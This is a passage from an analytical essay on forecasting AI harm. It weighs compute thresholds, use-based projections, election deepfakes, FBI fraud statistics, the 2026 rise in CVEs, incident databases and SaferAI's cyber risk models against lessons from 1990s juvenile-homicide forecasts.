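DiIulio made the same kind of calculation, but his figure of 6% came from a study of real boys. Nobody has followed a group of large AI models and recorded which led to serious harm. Counting every model above the compute threshold as dangerous assumes that the share is 100%.

The two calculations have the same weaknesses. DiIulio used five police contacts as a proxy for violence, and a compute threshold uses operations as a proxy for dangerous abilities. His 6% figure came from boys born in 1945. The EU's threshold dates from 2023, when only four models in Epoch AI's database were above it. Algorithms have improved since then, so a model that barely crosses the threshold in 2028 will probably be far more capable than one that barely crossed it in 2023.

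The assumption that a constant share of models is dangerous matters a lot. Suppose 10% (an invented figure) of the 23 models above the line in 2024 were dangerous. If the share stays at 10%, the number of dangerous models rises from 2.3 to 16.5 by 2028. If better algorithms push the share to 30%, the number reaches about 50. If better safeguards cut the share to 1.4%, the number doesn't rise.

Still, exposure matters more here than it did in the crime forecasts. Fox expected about 20% more teenagers, and a modest fall in the harm rate was enough to cancel that increase. Cancelling a sevenfold increase in models would take an 86% fall. However, Kumar and Manning's totals are cumulative, so they still include models that nobody uses anymore, while Fox's teenagers grew up and left the age group.

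Zimring tested DiIulio's method by applying it to boys who were already alive, and the same test works for a compute threshold if we apply it to existing models. About two dozen models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024. Anyone who claims that all 165 forecast models will be dangerous must also claim that those two dozen were dangerous, and show what harm they did.

### Hooker's case against thresholds

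Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points out that none of the policies explained why the line should be at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations rather than some other number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so they have little basis for choosing a threshold. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, get worse as models grow, but they already occur in models far below either line. The rules are also vague about which operations count, giving companies room to stay under the limit.

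Hooker's main evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a much larger one. Her stronger arguments are that better data and training methods get more performance from each operation, and that a model can improve by doing more computation while it answers.

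She recommends a threshold that moves automatically with the models released each year, and an index that combines several measures of risk.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept much of this. They describe compute as a "very crude proxy for risk" because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8, and compute affected risk in no other way, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5.

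But Heim and Koessler think Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They want regulators to use compute as an "initial filter" to decide which models to examine, and then to use capability tests to decide which safeguards to require. Compute suits the first step because developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test, and cloud companies can verify it without seeing the model's design. By their estimate, 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million, so the filter spares most small developers. The EU already does something similar with online platforms, which must assess their risks once they have 45 million users in the EU, whether or not they have caused any harm.

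Other researchers divide the work in much the same way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that capability is a better proxy for risk than compute is, and that it is easier to evaluate than risk itself because risk estimates are still highly unreliable. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for rules that place little burden on developers, such as registration, but calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before a government restricts how companies can use a model.

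This seems a good answer to Hooker's complaint that compute is a poor measure of risk. A filter can flag some harmless models because the next step is to test them, but missing a dangerous model is a serious error.

### What the filter misses

Reinforcement learning has been a problem for part of Heim and Koessler's argument. They advised regulators to count only pretraining, since fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and they expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. Within months, OpenAI's reasoning models showed how much training after pretraining could add. California was right to count this later training, as an explanatory recital in the EU's Act also does.

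Counting later training still leaves gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that thresholds ignore the computation a model uses while answering, and that developers can stay below them through distillation, in which a large "teacher" model helps train a smaller one. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that the smaller model could be nearly as capable as its teacher while using less than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the EU, regulators could still classify such a model by its capabilities.

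California's definition has no such alternative. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the definition has probably already excluded some of the world's most capable models. The law would still cover Anthropic if any of its other models crossed the threshold.

The EU's lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, has held up better. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (November 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that its predecessors GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so GLM 5.3 is probably above the EU's threshold too.

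A moving threshold of the kind Hooker recommends might miss a model like this. Kumar and Manning looked at one version, which would cover new models within a factor of ten of the largest so far. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. That is convenient for regulators, but a model that can break into browsers is still dangerous after someone trains a much bigger one.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower a fixed threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because smaller training runs can produce the same abilities. But as chips get cheaper, more small developers will cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. They cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP from $7 million in 2024 to about $2 million in 2028. To decide whether to raise or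 lower the threshold, regulators need to know what models just below it can do. They could test a sample of these models, which would also help them estimate how many dangerous ones the threshold misses.

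## Projecting AI harm from the number of users

One popular AI model can have hundreds of millions of users, and harms such as fraud depend on what some of them do with it. A count of models therefore reveals little about these harms. A projection based on use multiplies four numbers instead:

$$H = U \times u \times q \times \ell$$

$U$ is the number of users, $u$ the uses per user, $q$ the harmful events per use and $\ell$ the loss per event. The exposure is $Uu$, the total number of uses, and the harm rate is $q\ell$, the loss per use.

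Suppose in one year the number of users rises 50%, uses per user rise 40% and the loss per harmful event rises 30%, while better safeguards cut harmful events per use by 60%. Total use more than doubles, but total harm rises only about 9% (1.5 × 1.4 × 0.4 × 1.3 ≈ 1.09).

The hardest number to estimate is $q$, because it averages over people with very different intentions. Fraudsters have good reasons to try a new tool early. If the next hundred million users are mostly students and office workers, harmful events per use will fall even if every fraudster carries on as before. A forecaster who held the early value of $q$ constant would project far too much fraud. If criminals are slow to adopt the tool, the same method would project too little.

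### Adoption curves

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped adoption curve, which climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology runs out of people who might want it. The standard formula is the logistic function:

$$U(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-k(t-m)}}$$

$K$ is the ceiling, $m$ is the date when half of the eventual users have joined, and $k$ sets the speed. Long before $m$, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1, so the curve is roughly $Ke^{k(t-m)}$, an ordinary exponential. The relative growth rate is $k(1-U/K)$, so a technology that has reached 5% of its ceiling is still growing at 95% of its original rate.

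The table shows three invented services that each start with 10 million users and roughly double every year at first. The figures are in millions.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 4 billion | Ceiling of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 80 | 79 | 75 |
| 6 | 640 | 553 | 393 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 2,878 | 912 |

After three years the curves differ by less than 7%, well within the error of many user counts. By year ten, one curve is three times as high as another, and the curve without a ceiling exceeds the world's population.

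OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, doubling about every eight months. At that pace, everyone on Earth would be a weekly user by around the end of 2027, so growth has to slow. In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each, but a single instruction can now set an AI agent working for hours. Because use per person has no ceiling like the one on the number of users, exposure could keep growing long after that number levels off.

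### The 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk, and warned that AI was amplifying false information. Columbia Journalism Review's *Mindless Reply* (2024) describes a panic in the press, including an Associated Press analysis suggesting that AI could "perhaps threaten democracy itself".

These warnings contained no formal projection. The usual reasoning was that AI makes fakes almost free, so there will be far more of them, and more voters will be misled. This assumes that the harm done by each fake stays constant as the number of fakes grows.

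In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compared the fears with what happened. They examined all 78 cases in WIRED's database of AI use in the year's elections around the world. In 39 of them, nobody intended to deceive. For example, Venezuelan journalists used AI avatars to avoid government reprisals, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters.

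For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making a similar fake without AI, by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Campaigners who wanted to deceive people mostly didn't use AI. One American project found seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as crudely edited or slowed-down videos, as AI-generated items.

The best-known fake of the year was a robocall in President Biden's voice that told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the stunt. AI had cut the cost of the recording from perhaps a few hundred dollars to $1, but that saving was tiny compared with the fine.

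The study has some weaknesses. A fake that fooled everyone wouldn't be in the database, and a count of fakes doesn't measure how many people believed them. Saving a few hundred dollars per robocall is trivial for one call but not for ten thousand different ones. PolitiFact quotes a researcher who thinks deepfakes were quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties, even though AI didn't drive two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that AI wouldn't cause a misinformation apocalypse, so they were partly judging their own prediction.

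Still, they have a good explanation of why a large increase in fakes might do little harm. People mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe, and their attention is limited. Extra fakes compete for the same audience, so the harm per fake falls as the number of fakes rises. In that case, a forecaster can't project exposure and multiply it by a fixed harm rate, because the rate depends on exposure.

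Later evidence mostly fits this explanation. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because deception carries legal and reputational risks. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won easily, but the bulletin might have changed the result of a close race, and voters could believe a false report of a withdrawal without already wanting it to be true.

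The harm per AI use was certainly much lower than people feared, but nobody measured it in an earlier election, so we can't say whether it fell. The main reasons it was low seem to be that deceivers had weak incentives and that people who might change their minds were hard to reach. Better detection of fakes contributed little.

### Fraud losses of $40 billion

In January 2024 an employee of a Hong Kong firm sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with her chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of them deepfakes. Deloitte's *Deepfake banking fraud risk on the rise* begins with this case. It predicts that generative AI could enable American fraud losses to grow from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. Deloitte gives the growth rate as 32% a year, but those figures imply 34%.

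According to AI CERTs, a certification company, Deloitte's analysts scored 26 types of complaint to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for how much generative AI might increase each one. They then simulated three scenarios, and the $40 billion figure comes from the most aggressive.

The $40 billion is a forecast of total fraud in a world with generative AI, though news reports often treat it as the amount that criminals will steal with AI. The starting figure of $12.3 billion must cover fraud of every kind, because even in 2025 the FBI could link less than $1 billion of losses to AI. The forecast could therefore come true even if AI contributed little.

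So far the total is rising almost as fast as the aggressive scenario requires. Steady growth from $12.3 billion to $40 billion in 2027 would put losses at $22.2 billion in 2025. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million* reports that losses of all kinds rose 26% that year to $20.9 billion. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that $17.7 billion of this was what the FBI classes as cyber-enabled fraud. Reaching $40 billion by 2027 would take growth of 38% a year from the larger figure or 50% from the smaller one. If the larger figure kept growing at 26% a year, it would reach about $33 billion in 2027.

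In 2025, the FBI separately counted complaints that mentioned AI for the first time. It found 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 4% of all losses. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion that year, so even if AI caused all the fraud linked to it, that fraud would explain only about a fifth of the increase.

The true share could be much higher. Victims often can't tell whether a voice or a photograph was real, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that online crime actually cost $148 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have applied the same multiplier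 for unreported crime to every category. That multiplier doesn't correct for victims who report a crime without knowing that AI was involved.

The average loss in AI-linked complaints was about $39,900, compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Much of that gap may reflect a different mix of crimes. Investment scams, which tend to involve large sums, made up 71% of AI-linked losses and 41% of losses overall. An AI-assisted investment scam might cost its victim no more than one without AI.

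One year of data is too little to tell whether the harm rate of AI fraud is rising. For internet crime as a whole, the number of complaints rose 17% and the average loss rose about 7%. Splitting the increase in total losses the same way as the homicide figures attributes about $3.0 billion to more complaints and $1.3 billion to larger average losses. But a complaint is already a harmful event, so the split can't show whether criminals made more attempts or succeeded in a larger share of them.

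New capabilities probably matter more in fraud than in elections. Kapoor and Narayanan left four scam videos out of their argument about misinformation partly because a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing. A fraudster can also make money by fooling only one person. There is little sign yet that potential victims are learning fast enough to compensate. Reported losses among Americans over 60 rose 37% in 2025, while everyone else's rose about 20%.

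### 100,000 software flaws

A publicly disclosed software flaw that attackers might use normally gets a catalogue number, called a CVE. In February 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, used past records and publication trends to forecast the number of new CVEs that year. Its median forecast was 59,427, with a 90% range from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026).

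*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. With seven weeks left in the year, the count was still within FIRST's forecast range but far above the median. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, had counted 57,883 in the first eight months, so roughly 42,000 more appeared in the next eleven weeks. At that pace, the total would pass the top of the range in mid-December.

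The forecasters had updated their model in the meantime. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) raised the projection for the year to 65,632, including 5,499 for August, explicitly assuming that current publishing patterns would persist. Google counted 10,740 disclosures that August. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws, which the forecasters' past data could hardly have shown.

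Most flaws never hurt anyone, because attackers don't use them. The table compares all new flaws with those that attackers are known to have exploited. The last column adjusts for the unfinished year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Growth in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 48,150 | 100,222 by 13 November | +140% |
| Exploited flaws, VulnCheck | 884 | 1,363 by 13 November | +78% |
| Exploited flaws, Google | 127 | 141 by end of August | +67% |

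VulnCheck's 2025 figure comes from VulnCheck (2026), and Google's figures come from Greig (2026), in *Google*. Google's list is much shorter than VulnCheck's, but both grew quickly.

By VulnCheck's count, the share of flaws that were exploited fell from 1.8% to 1.4%. With 2026 scaled up to a full year, the growth in flaws adds about 1,070 exploited flaws, and the lower share removes about 390. This is the reverse of what happened to Fox's forecast, because the exploited share fell by only a quarter while the number of flaws more than doubled. The share would have had to fall by 58% to keep the number of exploited flaws from rising.

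A constant-rate projection would have been much too high in the first half of the year but close in the second. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the number of new flaws rose 45% from the previous half-year, while exploited flaws rose only 10%, to 495. Had the exploited share stayed constant, the number would have been about 650. From July to mid-November, roughly 65,000 more flaws appeared. At a rate of 1.4%, about 910 of them would have been exploited, while VulnCheck's list grew by about 870.

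If the two VulnCheck figures count the same thing, the number of newly exploited flaws rose from about 80 a month to more than 190. That needs confirming, because the US government's list grew more slowly. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to that list by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025.

The jump also casts doubt on a comforting comparison in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), which likens the new disclosures to heavy rain and the dangerous flaws to the much smaller amount of water that could flood a house. The article reports that the share of flaws needing fast action has held steady and that the burden of patching them stays flat. Both can't remain true while the total climbs, because 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is twice as much work as 1.4% of 50,000.

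The share of flaws that were attacked fell partly because a criminal group that already has a reliable way into a company gains little from a hundred more. Garrity found that about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025, although far more were available.

Defenders may also benefit from the search for flaws. A flaw that AI finds in 2026 may have been in the software for ten years. Finding it raises the count of known flaws without making anyone less safe, and patching it makes users safer. Of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, 14 were exploited, which is about the same rate as for other flaws. That number will probably rise, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

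New capabilities have the opposite effect. The median time from a software flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers suspect that attackers use AI to compare a program before and after a patch, work out what the patch fixed, and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw, a group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had joined in within a week.

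Google's monthly averages fit this suspicion. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days, which attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them, rose only from 8 to 11. Subtracting the zero-days shows that exploitation of already known flaws nearly tripled, from 2.5 a month to 7.

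Part of the fall in the exploited share may not be real. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which is why Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by all flaws. jericho (2026), in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*, points out that the Linux kernel team gives a number to almost any bug, on the grounds that any bug could be a security problem. The team published the third-highest number of CVEs in 2025. Numbering harmless bugs lowers the exploited share without making anyone safer. The share also mixes flaws of different ages, since attackers often use old ones. VulnCheck's 884 exploited flaws equal 1.8% of the flaws published in 2025, but by the end of that year attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws published in it.

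### What incident databases count

Many people who want to track AI harm directly use incident databases. The AI Incident Database collects cases that volunteers and researchers submit, mostly from news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to pick out incidents from news articles. In both, an event gets in only if somebody noticed it, suspected AI and wrote about it:

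$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{actual incidents} \times \text{share recorded}$$

If the share of AI harms recorded in a database rises from 5% to 10%, the recorded total doubles even if the actual amount of harm stays the same. The share is likely to rise when newspapers assign reporters to AI, or when the database gets more staff or better software. Arrest counts have the same weakness, because they reflect police work as well as crime.

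News coverage has a bias that arrest counts mostly lack. Police keep arresting burglars when burglary is common, but a newspaper that gave a page to the first cloned-voice kidnapping scam may ignore the thousandth. Incident counts in a database built on news can therefore rise too fast while a harm is new and too slowly once it becomes common. Extrapolating from the early years would overestimate the harm, while relying on the later years might lead someone to conclude that the problem was going away.

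Databases also have different criteria for inclusion. One supposed deepfake in WIRED's election database was a video of a hired actor. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had 133 entries, compared with WIRED's 78, though it started in September 2023. An arrest at least requires suspicion of a legally defined offence, even if officers apply the definition unevenly.

The FBI's new AI category will have these problems too. Its 22,364 complaints are the first data point, and the number will probably rise in the next report as victims learn to mention AI and the FBI gets better at asking about it. A forecaster who uses 2025 as the base year could easily mistake that increase for a rise in fraud.

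## How to project a risk when the harm rate can change

Fox's 1997 forecast was a single line. In mid-1999, Land and McCall instead gave a range wide enough to allow for large changes in the homicide rate. They projected how many males aged 14 to 17 would commit homicide in each year from 1998 to 2007, and treated black and white males separately because their rates were so different.

### Land and McCall's range

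For each group, they set the lower bound at 25% of its lowest homicide rate between 1980 and 1997, and the upper bound at 125% of its highest. The rates below are per 100,000.

| | Lowest rate | Lower bound | Highest rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black males, 14–17 | 47.6 | 11.9 | 244.1 | 305.1 |
| White males, 14–17 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 22.4 | 28.0 |

They let each rate move in a straight line from its 1997 level to the bound over five years, held it there until 2007, and multiplied it by the Census Bureau's population projections.

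The lower bound had to allow for the steep fall then under way, because the teenage rate had probably dropped another 15 to 20% in 1998 alone. The upper bound rests on Land and McCall's guess that if rates reached 125% of the old record, a strong public outcry would lead police, schools, churches and community groups to push them down again.

The upper bound was about 6,200 offenders in 2005. The lower bound appeared only as a line on a graph, but it works out to roughly 330 using the populations implied by the upper bound. The most likely path within that range was projected to fall until 2002 and then rise slightly as the teenage population grew.

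That is what happened. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the number of teenage killers fell from 2,677 in 1997 to 1,477 in 2002, then rose to 1,612 in 2005. These figures include girls and other races, but almost all teenage killers are male and the range is far too wide for this to matter. Population growth, the expected cause of the rise, accounts for only about 50 of the 138 offenders added between 2003 and 2005. A small increase in the rate accounts for the rest.

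The path was easier to get right because Land and McCall had already seen several years of falling rates and put no numbers on the path. They expected it to drift towards the middle of the range after 2002, and the middle in 2005 was about 3,300, twice the actual figure.

### Is so wide a range any use?

The upper bound for 2005 is about 19 times the lower one. The range contains the true figure, but it is too wide for a juvenile court to plan a budget around. It also contains Fox's forecast of almost 5,000 and excludes only his upper line. When Land and McCall called the frightening forecasts "relatively implausible", they were relying on their judgement of where in the range the outcome would fall.

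Even a range this wide can fail, because bounds taken from past rates allow for a repeat of something like the crack epidemic but not for the first one. If someone had applied the same method in 1984 to the Bureau's rates for everyone aged 14 to 17, the highest rate since 1976 would have been 13.0 per 100,000 and the upper bound 16.3. The actual rate passed that bound in 1988 and reached 31.3 in 1993. Applied in 1994, when the record included that surge, the method would have given a range of about 400 to 6,800 offenders for 2005, which contains the actual number.

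The 1984 test also counts against the guess about public outcry. Americans became alarmed about teenage violence, yet the rate kept climbing for five years after it passed 125% of its old record. A public reaction may eventually bring a rate down, but it can't be relied on to limit how high the rate goes first.

Land and McCall gave their range a confidence level of 90 or 95%. Official population projections have often lacked one, so users can't tell whether to expect the true figure to fall within the range 25% of the time or 99.9%. The National Academies' *Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models* discusses this problem.

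In *The Accuracy of Population Projections*, Stoto (1983) compared old projections by the Census Bureau and the United Nations with the actual populations, and expressed each error as a difference in the yearly growth rate. For developed regions, the typical error (one standard deviation) was about 0.3 percentage points a year, which makes a 25-year projection about 8% too high or too low. From this he estimated a two-thirds chance that the American population in 2000 would be between 241 and 280 million. The Census Bureau's high and low projections were about the same, so its range should contain the outcome roughly two-thirds of the time.

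Stoto inferred this from the size of the errors, though Land and McCall report it as if he had counted how often the official range contained the actual figure. It was also his optimistic estimate. Errors in the American projections alone were larger, about 0.5 points, which implies that the official range would contain the actual figure less than half the time. In the first check, the 1980 census counted 226.5 million people, more than the Census Bureau's high projection of 224.1 million, made in 1977.

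Stoto also found that projections made in the same year tended to err in the same direction. All the projections from 1945 and 1950 were too low, because the forecasters hadn't foreseen the baby boom, and all the later ones were too high. So agreement among forecasters working at the same time is weak evidence that they are right.

Land and McCall recommend shorter forecasts and frequent updates, and the Bureau's figures support this advice. Between 1976 and 2005, the teenage homicide rate changed by a median of 9% from one year to the next, and by 39% at most. Over five-year spans, it changed by a median factor of 1.6, and by a factor of 2.8 at most.

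### A range for AI harm

The same approach works for AI if a forecaster can put bounds on the harm rate. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that uses of an AI system grow 2.5-fold a year for three years, or 15.6-fold in all, while the harm per use ends up somewhere between one-twentieth and twice its present value. Total harm, as a multiple of today's, then lies between

$$2.5^3 \times 0.05 \approx 0.8 \quad\text{and}\quad 2.5^3 \times 2 \approx 31$$

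A constant-rate projection would give 15.6. The range is much less precise, but a planner can still conclude from it that total harm will grow unless the harm rate falls by more than 94%. Anyone who expects no growth has to explain what would cause such a large fall.

A forecaster can work out what is worth measuring by splitting the harm rate into harmful events per use and loss per event. Suppose harmful events per use end up between a tenth of today's level and the same level, and loss per event ends up between half and double today's. If growth in use is also uncertain, at between twofold and threefold a year, the range for total harm widens to between 0.4 and 54 times today's. The table shows how much of that spread would remain if the forecaster could learn one of the three quantities exactly.

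| Quantity learned | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|
| None | 135 |
| Growth in use | 40 |
| Loss per harmful event | 34 |
| Harmful events per use | 14 |

The number of harmful events per use matters most here because it has the widest range. Growth in use, which is usually the easiest of the three to measure, matters least.

The range from 0.4 to 54 is somewhat too wide, since its endpoints require all three quantities to reach their extremes together. If they vary independently and each range is a 90% interval, the combined 90% interval is about 1 to 20. But they may not be independent, because a more capable model could attract more users and also make each fraud more profitable.

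An AI company could estimate harmful events per use by reviewing a random sample of uses. If one use in 10,000 is fraudulent, a sample of a million contains about 100 frauds, give or take 20, which is enough to notice if the rate later halves. A single sample gives only today's rate and doesn't narrow the three-year range, but repeating the review every few months would show whether the rate is rising or falling. Reviewers will miss frauds that look like ordinary letters, but the trend will still be visible if they miss about the same share of frauds each time.

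### Modelling cyberattacks step by step

The research group SaferAI has tried to model AI-assisted cyberattacks in this way, factor by factor. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. In each of them, the expected damage per year is

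$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, such as getting into a network, gaining administrator access and moving to other machines. The chance of success is the product of the chances of the steps, each given that the previous ones worked. In a hypothetical attack with five steps, raising the chance of each step from 60% to 70% roughly doubles the overall chance, from 8% to 17%.

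Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers without AI, using security reports and past cases. They then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve problems of a given difficulty on one of two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts made, discussed and revised estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the process cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts.

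The AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and decreased it in two. The decreases may be partly an artifact of using simulated experts, which tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates. This lowers the average when the original range includes rare, very large losses.

Murray and colleagues could compare people with simulated experts only on the ransomware scenario. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the people expected far larger increases in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' totals for the other eight scenarios could therefore be much too low, though nobody has shown that the people were right. One person apparently overlooked the starting value and gave an estimate that was a third of it.

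Uncertainty grew with the AI's capability. All four factors contributed about equally to it, so no single measurement would remove most of the uncertainty, unlike in the invented example above.

The models also hold defences constant, which is the same kind of assumption that made the crime forecasts fail. A critic commenting on SaferAI's summary objects that attacks will multiply if they become very profitable, and that companies losing money will improve their defences. The critic would rather ask experts to estimate the total damage directly, so that their estimates can account for these reactions. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single total wouldn't show where the risk comes from. But it agrees that the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static.

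The critic seems right that these reactions could change the answer completely. If Hope is correct, burglary in Britain fell partly because households bought locks. Murray and colleagues left out defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Leaving them out may be a reasonable simplification for a year or two, but not for much longer.

The tests used to measure AI capability also go out of date. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that by April 2026 the leading models were close to the maximum score on many hacking tests. If two models solve every problem, a risk model based on those scores predicts the same damage for both, even if one is much better at hacking.

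SaferAI hasn't yet compared its results with real incidents, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a test that DiIulio's superpredator forecast lacked. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no effect, the modellers can review the model.

Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact numbers to make decisions, but think comparisons between risks can already help. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, makes a similar point. Two models may give very different estimates of total damage but still identify the same defence, out of three, as the one that would prevent the most.

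SaferAI's favourite precedent is a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Critics attacked its probabilities, and the nuclear regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had also found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor events rather than the catastrophic failures that regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident began that way the same year. This example shows that a model's list of causes can be useful even when its estimate of the total risk is unreliable, though one case doesn't prove that rough models usually help.

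### Which remedies carry over

Land and McCall's advice suits common AI harms fairly well. Anyone forecasting fraud, for example, can publish a range and update it every few months, as FIRST did for software flaws in 2026.

Forecasters of AI harm mostly lack the kind of long record from which Land and McCall took their highest and lowest rates. The FBI's figures on AI-linked fraud cover a single year, so they give no range, and bounds have to come from older kinds of fraud or from judgement. Many other AI risks have no estimate at all. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds only limited research that gives explicit risk estimates for the most advanced models.

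AI forecasters also have to keep revising the growth rates behind their projections. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend. Over three years, the November estimate implies 23-fold growth and the February one about 200-fold.

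Catastrophic AI harm is harder to project because there is no observed rate to put bounds around. Jackson and colleagues note that the catastrophes these models are meant to anticipate haven't happened, and that waiting for one in order to check the models would defeat their purpose. A good track record on ordinary questions doesn't help much either. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. There is an 82% chance that it won't happen within ten years, in which case a forecaster who said 0% every year will have a better record than one who correctly said 2%.

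Public reaction also works differently for AI risk. Teenage homicide rose for years before it fell, and the country could wait for the fall, though many people died in the meantime. If a single AI event did permanent damage on a huge scale, any reaction would come too late. Smaller incidents and near misses might provoke a reaction earlier, but Jackson and colleagues say these are poorly documented.

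Forecasters can estimate the cost of an event that has never happened. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would help insurers and governments see whether they could pay for a disaster, though its likelihood is harder to estimate than its cost.

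### Acting on a poorly supported risk

Arithmetic gives a good reason to act on such risks anyway. Suppose that some kind of AI misuse costs $1 billion in an ordinary year and $500 billion in one year out of a hundred (invented figures). The average is about $6 billion a year, and five-sixths of it comes from the rare bad year. Yet a 20-year record has an 82% chance of containing no bad year, so a forecaster who trusted it would probably put the average at $1 billion. Murray and colleagues think their own method may handle such extremes badly, because experts find them hard to estimate. They suggest modelling extremes separately and telling decision-makers how likely damage is to exceed a given amount.

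The case against waiting for better evidence is stronger if the harm from a bad year is irreversible, because waiting makes sense only if someone will be able to use the evidence.

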